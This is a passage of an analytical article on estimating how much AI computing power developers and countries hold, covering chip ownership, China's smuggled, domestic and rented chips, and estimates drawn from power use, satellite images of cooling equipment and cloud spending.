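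The ownership of AI chips is easier to estimate than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the large buyers using financial analysts' estimates of how much each spends with Nvidia, and checks those estimates against the buyers' total investment.

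The remainder goes into a category called "Other", which, like any residual estimate, can be wrong. Epoch AI (2026) found in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category. The mistake added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent, to its world total.

Google shows how far apart ownership and use can be. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google owned nearly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were running. The chief financial officer of Google's parent company said that about half of its machine learning compute went to the cloud business. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses part of the cloud half, because business customers run Gemini there. Epoch AI put that part at 35 percent, and DeepMind's part of the other half at 57 percent:

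3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

The half is a disclosed figure, but the 35 and 57 percent are largely guesses. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and the second from 40 to 80 percent. This uncertainty makes the 90% interval for DeepMind wide, even though Google's total is fairly well known. The estimate for Meta has the same problem. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but its AI lab shared them with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the lab's share "vibe-sy".

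The table below shows how much compute the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for xAI's, which is rougher.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
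| xAI | 0.65 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.2 million chips, which is 39 percent of the world total if 16 million were running and 51 percent if only 12 million were. The 51 percent figure is a little too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. So the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising systems, image generators, scientific models and many other uses.

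Chips can also change users without moving. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Sales and ownership figures would not have shown that a large part of xAI's compute now counted toward a competitor's total.

### China's chips

China is the closest case to Soviet secrecy. Companies that buy smuggled chips have every reason to hide them, Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The balance for the country as a whole has four main terms:

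compute available to Chinese companies = licensed imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad

The next table gives estimates for each term at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The figures for licensed imports and the central figures for rented capacity are rough calculations from published totals.

| Term | Estimate | Range | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 300,000–450,000 | Not much wider | Nvidia's revenue and prices |
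| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Court cases, press reports and black-market sellers |
| Domestic production | 745,000 | About 600,000–900,000 | Analysts' counts and company accounts |
| Capacity rented abroad | 500,000–1.1 million | 670,000–9 million | Subtraction, or limits based on cloud companies' chips |

*Licensed imports* are chips that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China. After the United States restricted the best chips in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers. China bought almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, because each H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing speed.

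Earlier weakened chips, the A800 and H800, make up most of the rest, and their total is estimated by subtraction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies about 1.2 million. Subtracting domestic production from these figures leaves 300,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents for all licensed imports.

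This term could grow quickly. The US government has since agreed to license the much more powerful H200, provided sales to China don't reduce the supply for American customers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Huang said in March that Nvidia was starting to make H200s for China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same calculating speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

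### What China makes itself

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000) in 2025.

That interval looks too narrow, because it rests on other analysts' counts, which differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 805,000 chips, mostly the newer Ascend 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein counted 700,000, only half of them 910Cs. A 910C is worth about 0.78 of an H100 and the older 910B about 0.34, so Bernstein's count works out to around 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's interval. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 chips, but it may have left out chips with imported parts. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's count because its work was more detailed.

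Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and has to publish an annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices, which left about 110,000 AI chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei does not publish the same figures, which would resolve most of the disagreement about this term.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output in the next few years, so memory supply gives analysts another way to check claims about that output. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

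### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, starting from opposite ends of the trade.

The first method starts with chips reported missing outside China in court cases and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About half come from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

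Nobody knows what share of smuggling gets detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly because investigators catch about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. If the known cases add up to 200,000 H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80 percent means a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10 percent means 2 million.

The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get the estimate of 660,000.

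The sellers are fairly easy to find because selling these chips is legal inside China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose work Epoch AI built on, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips that do not exist, and several can advertise the same chips.

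### Customs records

Customs records provide another check. Two countries should record every legal shipment, one as an export and the other as an import, and smuggling can leave a gap between the two records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap makes sense if smugglers had to hide the chips from officials in Malaysia but not in China.

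The difference is $3.2 billion. That would buy around 90,000 H100-equivalents in H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, or about 180,000 in Blackwell servers at about $45,000 per chip. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, which would make both numbers smaller. The difference is good evidence of a large trade through Malaysia, but it covers only one route, so it can't confirm or rule out a total of 660,000.

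Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with AI. Tom's Hardware, which reported a surge in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, noted that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Trade records for Canadian wheat left no such doubt about what was shipped.

More recent evidence suggests the total may be higher than Epoch AI's central estimate. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That would be about 1.0 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, and 1.8 million if they were all Blackwells. But their figure may include most of an additional year of smuggling, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

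### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia or the United States. American export rules generally allowed this until November 2026. These chips count toward another country's total in import data and toward the cloud company's total in ownership data, so neither shows that the user is Chinese.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The range comes from taking the 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud companies own, subtracting what American AI developers use, and estimating how much of the rest Chinese companies could be renting. The upper limit is far too high to be realistic, because many other customers rent chips too. The post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real number.

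Estimating rented compute by subtraction gives smaller figures that disagree. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western capacity. Subtracting about 1.1 million for legal imports and domestic production, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips, leaves about 1.1 million for rented chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's compute. If that was already true at the end of 2025, rented chips probably accounted for no more than about 500,000.

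ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand side, by adding up how much computing power China's AI industry would need. The result was 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, so the agreement is encouraging, but the demand-side estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and its author accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Smuggled chips are also hard to count separately from rented ones. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled but acknowledges that perhaps none of them reached China. Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. An analyst who counted all of Megaspeed's purchases as rented capacity and the missing chips as smuggled would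 count the same 50,000 twice.

Most of the uncertainty about how much compute Chinese companies can use comes from rented capacity. Its upper and lower limits differ by more than 8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.3 million for smuggled chips and about 300,000 for domestic production. The limits for rented capacity are not a 90% interval, and a realistic range would be much narrower, but there is no good evidence for choosing one. For chips physically inside China, the biggest uncertainty is smuggling. Knowing Huawei's exact output would barely improve either total, just as exact import figures barely improved estimates of the Soviet harvest.

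### The rule on remote access

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could shrink the rented term. It requires companies to get a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. If release times depended only on compute, that would imply that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. They also depend on research, data and staff, so this is weak evidence about the share, but it does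 suggest that the company relies heavily on rented chips.

The rule could make rented capacity easier to measure. ChinaTalk had argued that Washington could not know how China was using American compute unless cloud companies had to verify their customers' identities. License applications should give the US government some of that information, although outsiders may never see it. But companies may now rent through intermediaries to avoid the rule, which would make their use harder to detect.

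Some demand may also move to smuggled chips. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months. If the same happens again, a fall in rented capacity will overstate how much compute Chinese companies have lost.

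## Estimating compute from electric power and satellite images

An AI chip needs the same electricity whether a company bought it, rented it or smuggled it, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A large data center therefore needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Analysts can estimate how many chips a site holds from the number of megawatts it can use. Sometimes the company discloses that number, and otherwise analysts work it out from permits and satellite images.

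### From megawatts to chips

Power figures for data centers come in two kinds, and companies often don't specify which one they mean. *Facility power* is the total the site can draw, including power for cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. *IT power* is what the computers alone can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the organization's database of AI data centers, normally assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

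Dividing IT power by the power that each chip needs gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × overhead)

A server uses more power per chip than the chip's data sheet lists, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. For an H100, the server power is 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 1,453 watts. A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100.

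A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s. It could run only 48,000 GB200s, but they would have the computing power of about 121,000 H100s.

The table below shows what changes if the 100 megawatts is facility power. It also includes Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which needs about 871 watts and is about two-thirds as fast as an H100. The last three columns are in H100-equivalents.

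| Meaning of "100 megawatts" | IT power (megawatts) | All H100s | All GB200s | All Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 | 69,000 | 121,000 | 75,000 |
| Facility power, ratio of 1.2 | 83 | 57,000 | 101,000 | 63,000 |
| Facility power, ratio of 1.4 | 71 | 49,000 | 86,000 | 54,000 |

An analyst who mistook facility power for IT power, and H100s for GB200s, could overestimate a site's compute by a factor of 2.5.

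### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI disclosed that it was using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. With 1.9 gigawatts of IT power, it could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate lies between the two, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

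For this estimate, Epoch AI had to guess which chips OpenAI was using. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multiyear contracts, so Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. A longer delay means more old chips and less compute per megawatt. This uncertainty alone could lower the result by about 17 percent or raise it by about 16 percent.

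The overhead matters about as much, because it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.35. Epoch AI also allows for the true total to be between 10 percent lower and 20 percent higher than OpenAI's own figure. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt makes a difference of less than 2 percent.

The largest single error would come from misreading OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts. If it means facility power, the computers had only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives this reading only a 10 percent chance, partly because technology companies more commonly quote IT power and partly because the reading gives just over a million H100-equivalents, which seems surprisingly low. The second reason is weaker, since it uses an expectation about the answer to choose an input.

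Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by up to about 25 percent. For the other chips, an estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending is almost the same as the one based on power.

An estimate based on electric power alone would have understated the growth of OpenAI's compute. The company's power rose 9.5-fold in two years, but Epoch AI estimates that its compute rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

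The main figure for Anthropic's power comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI used a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in its estimate of Anthropic's compute. The mix of chips matters less, since raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20 to 80 percent of Anthropic's power lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

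### Measuring a site from above

Most sites have no published figure as clear as OpenAI's, so analysts look at the cooling. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat usually takes rows of chillers or cooling towers on the roof or beside the building, which look like boxes with fans on top in satellite images. Analysts also look for backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, which together with the cooling equipment distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

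Counting cooling units to find a site's power is the same kind of measurement as the CIA's use of settling tanks to find how much ore Muruntau could process. To get the conversion ratio, Epoch AI fitted equations to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The equations estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

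The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, an image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these measurements, the equations gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow comes to 211.7 megawatts.

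Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. When it compared the equations' results with other figures, such as estimates from the number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. But it had adjusted the equations to fit these cases, so the errors at a new site are probably larger. It thinks 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

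Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Air quality permits provide another check. American data centers normally need one for their diesel generators, and it lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. The generators can often support the whole site at its peak, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have too few to do so. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts of facility power per building, after six sources gave figures between 139 and 190.

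A permit can also cover equipment that hasn't been installed. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, at the Southaven gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's data center in nearby Memphis. None of them had arrived by mid-May, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Satellite images instead showed about 59 temporary turbines with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. An analyst who added the permitted capacity to the capacity seen in the images would have counted almost twice the real power supply.

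### Project Rainier

Amazon's Project Rainier supplies Anthropic with computing power, and its main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on finished roofs, generators and permits because the buildings use outside air for cooling and have no chillers or cooling towers to count.

In October 2025 Amazon announced that seven buildings held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). Epoch AI estimates those buildings at 398 megawatts and 300,000 H100-equivalents. That much computing power would take about 457,000 Trainium2 chips, 9 percent fewer than 500,000. Epoch AI has updated its page since the announcement, so Amazon's figure may have influenced the estimate.

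The figures for the next nine buildings use the same power per building, about 57 megawatts, which gives 626 megawatts for eleven buildings in December 2025 and 910 for sixteen in March 2026. Epoch AI normally assumes that each building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready.

Assumptions about construction time now decide which data center ranks first by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. But 127 of New Carlisle's megawatts are in two buildings that still had unfinished equipment in June, when Epoch AI got its latest detailed image. Epoch AI estimates that they started running in October. If they didn't, New Carlisle has 910 megawatts and ranks second. Colossus 2 has more computing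 power either way, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents compared with New Carlisle's 818,000, because its Nvidia chips are more efficient.

### Colossus 2 and the SpaceX filing

Colossus 2 allows a better comparison between images and disclosed figures. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX's prospectus, made public in May 2026, describes the first group of computers there as about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 megawatts of "compute power".

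Epoch AI believes that the 210 megawatts of "compute power" covers the servers alone. In that case IT power was about 239 megawatts, and the chiller figure was 16 percent too low. If the 210 megawatts already includes overhead, the chiller figure was only 5 percent too low. The chip count supports Epoch AI's reading, because 210 megawatts divided among 110,000 chips is about 1,909 watts each, which is closer to the 1,833 watts that a GB200 needs in its server than to the 2,090 watts it needs with overhead.

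The images were also more accurate than the owner's announcements. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. The prospectus later listed a second group of 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI dates to April. Even with that group, the site's IT power was about 490 megawatts, less than half what Musk had claimed three months earlier.

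### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded that the northern zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it had few cooling towers. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

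Epoch AI next had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had colored ghost images. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. There were also cars parked outside one of the buildings. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

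Because some racks were probably empty, Epoch AI multiplied the power by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. This lowered its estimate for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to 216, of which 170 were in the three running buildings.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye assumed each building had the mix of chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, compared with less than twice for OpenAI.

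As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold in time to reach it. This share is plausible, but it is not independent evidence, because they had already used the same sales estimates to choose the chips.

The central estimate is that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Comparing electricity alone would have given 18 percent, but Huawei's chips need much more power for the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only 13 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

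Analysts are less sure how much power Huawei's chips need than how much Nvidia's do. For another site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents from 221 megawatts, also based on 910Cs. That is about 560 per megawatt, 17 percent more than the estimate for Horinger.

### Could a large data center stay hidden?

The builders of these data centers made little effort to hide them. Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and Musk posted about Colossus 2 online. Analysts would have no such leads for an undeclared site and would have to find it from its physical traces or from records of what went into it.

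Construction is probably the easiest trace to find. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of cleared land and buildings like the ones in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. But these searches covered only a single county and a business park, and searching a whole country would be much more work.

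A large site also needs an unusual amount of electricity. New Carlisle can draw more power than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Supplying that much takes a large substation or a power plant next to the site. In the United States, building either one creates permits and other public records, but a government that wanted to keep a site secret could withhold them. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, although the cables still run outside.

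A data center's heat is much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that chillers make large data centers difficult to conceal, and infrared cameras can detect the heat they release. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a 700-megawatt site in Texas that the company SatVu imaged by satellite, showing where heat escapes to within 3.5 meters. The satellite's camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

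So far, researchers have mostly used heat to study places they already knew about. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which thermal images indicated that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. In the Phoenix area, researchers from Arizona State University found that the air downwind of data centers was 0.7 to 0.9 degrees Celsius warmer on average than the air upwind. They could measure the effect only up to about 540 meters away, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. A gigawatt data center would be visible from that distance without measuring heat.

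Supply records can show that chips are missing from a list of known sites without showing where they are. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure is not a detection rate, because the database concentrates on large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and because most owners of the unlisted sites have probably not tried to hide them.

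The missing share is also far too uncertain to reveal one secret site. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 0.5 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales was off by about 7 percent when checked against Huang's figures.

Spending is a more promising indicator for a very large site. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site needs about $2.6 billion of computing equipment. Purchases that large would be hard to keep out of suppliers' records, but perhaps not impossible, since prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting a similar amount, $2.5 billion in chips.

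There is no good basis for estimating the odds of finding an undeclared data center, because that would require knowing how many had escaped detection. Epoch AI had the same problem with smuggled chips and used detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud instead, but those rates have little to do with finding buildings.

Small or scattered sites are harder to find than large ones. A 10-megawatt site can hold about 7,000 H100s and fit into an ordinary-looking building, and its electricity use and cooling equipment would not stand out among normal data centers and factories. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together account for a significant amount of compute. Some larger sites, such as Amazon's, have no obvious cooling equipment, though this design should become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

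Even an announced project is hard to measure when it is spread out. Meta's Prometheus project in New Albany uses weatherproof tents, leased space and Meta's own buildings. Epoch AI needed land-use maps and gas turbine permits as well as images of the cooling equipment to estimate its capacity, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Checking a declared site is much easier, because inspectors know where to look and what they should see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future agreements on AI. It warns against relying only on permits and company publications.

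### Capacity and use

A photograph of cooling equipment, like a count of chips, shows only how much computing a site could do. An electricity bill would better indicate how busy the site was, but it would not identify the model the chips were training or the customers they were serving.

Several companies share the chips at Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), xAI was training Grok 5 there while renting capacity to Anthropic. The site needs the same chillers however the companies divide the chips, so no satellite image could show how much of the site xAI was using for Grok 5.

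Establishing what a group of computers ran would require evidence from the operator. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) studies how an operator could prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work, using evidence about the data entering and leaving the computers. Such a method could help enforce an agreement the operator had accepted, but it would not help an outsider who has only a photograph.

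## Estimating compute from cloud spending and company filings

A satellite image cannot show which company is using the chips in a data center, but that company has to pay for them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so their cloud bills indicate how much compute they had. The CIA could convert the dollar value of Soviet gold sales into tons because gold had a published price, but large cloud customers negotiate their prices privately, so price is the least certain number in the compute estimate.

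### From dollars to chips

The calculation is:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

The formula assumes that the customer pays for all 8,760 hours in a year, even when the chips are idle, as it would under a long contract. The price is per H100-equivalent, not per physical chip. In August 2025, for example, SemiAnalysis found that long contracts cost about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. Since a GB200 is about 2.53 times as fast, both cost about $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent.

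Epoch AI used this formula to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, because it had no figure for the company's electric power that year. The news site The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Those are totals for whole years, but the formula needs the rate at which Anthropic was spending on December 31, 2024. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 6.8 ÷ 2.5 = 2.72 a year, that rate was:

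2.5 × ln(2.72) ÷ (1 − 1/2.72) ≈ $4.0 billion a year

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI thought that growth had probably been faster late in 2025, which means that spending was lower at the start of the year. It therefore reduced the rate to $3.58 billion. With a price of $1.95 an hour, the result is:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

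Epoch AI had to guess the hourly price Anthropic paid for chips. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it had multiyear contracts and rented many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. But its bill may also have included costs other than chips, so Epoch AI used a somewhat higher price to avoid overestimating the number of chips. At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would pay for 272,000 H100-equivalents, and at $2.50 it would pay for 163,000. The timing of growth affects the estimate almost as much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the spending rate, $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, gives between 160,000 and 262,000 H100-equivalents at the central price.

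The formula is less useful for companies that own their chips, because they don't pay a rental price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research but also includes philanthropy and legal costs. Epoch AI thinks Google's own chips cost the company less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went to compute, Google DeepMind would have had over a million H100-equivalents for research alone. Epoch AI considers that figure perhaps too high and did not use the calculation in its main estimate.

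### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that the company had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only 6 percent below the 1.74 million it estimated from electric power. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the 90 percent interval for the spending-based estimate runs from 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

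The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method gives 384,000, which imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold, respectively, in 2025. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI published its power capacity for each year-end, whereas the year-end spending rate had to be worked out from annual totals.

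The conversion ratios are largely independent, because the power estimate depends on how many watts an Nvidia server needs and the spending estimate depends on rental prices. The agreement between the two estimates for 2025 is therefore decent evidence that both ratios are about right.

The starting figures are less independent, because both come from OpenAI's own account of its business and no outsider measured either one. The spending figures omit the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI did not pay for them. The power figures probably omit those chips too, so comparing the two estimates would not reveal the gap. The CIA's two calculations for the Muruntau gold plant had a similar weakness, since both used the same guess about the richness of the ore.

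Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, which suggests that it is the company. Companies often use 10 percent of revenue as the threshold for disclosing a large customer, but Nvidia's wording does not make clear whether the company passed it.

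### Anthropic's prospectus and the press reports

Anthropic's prospectus allows press reports to be compared with company accounts, much as the Soviet harvest data released in 1986 allowed grain estimates to be compared with official figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

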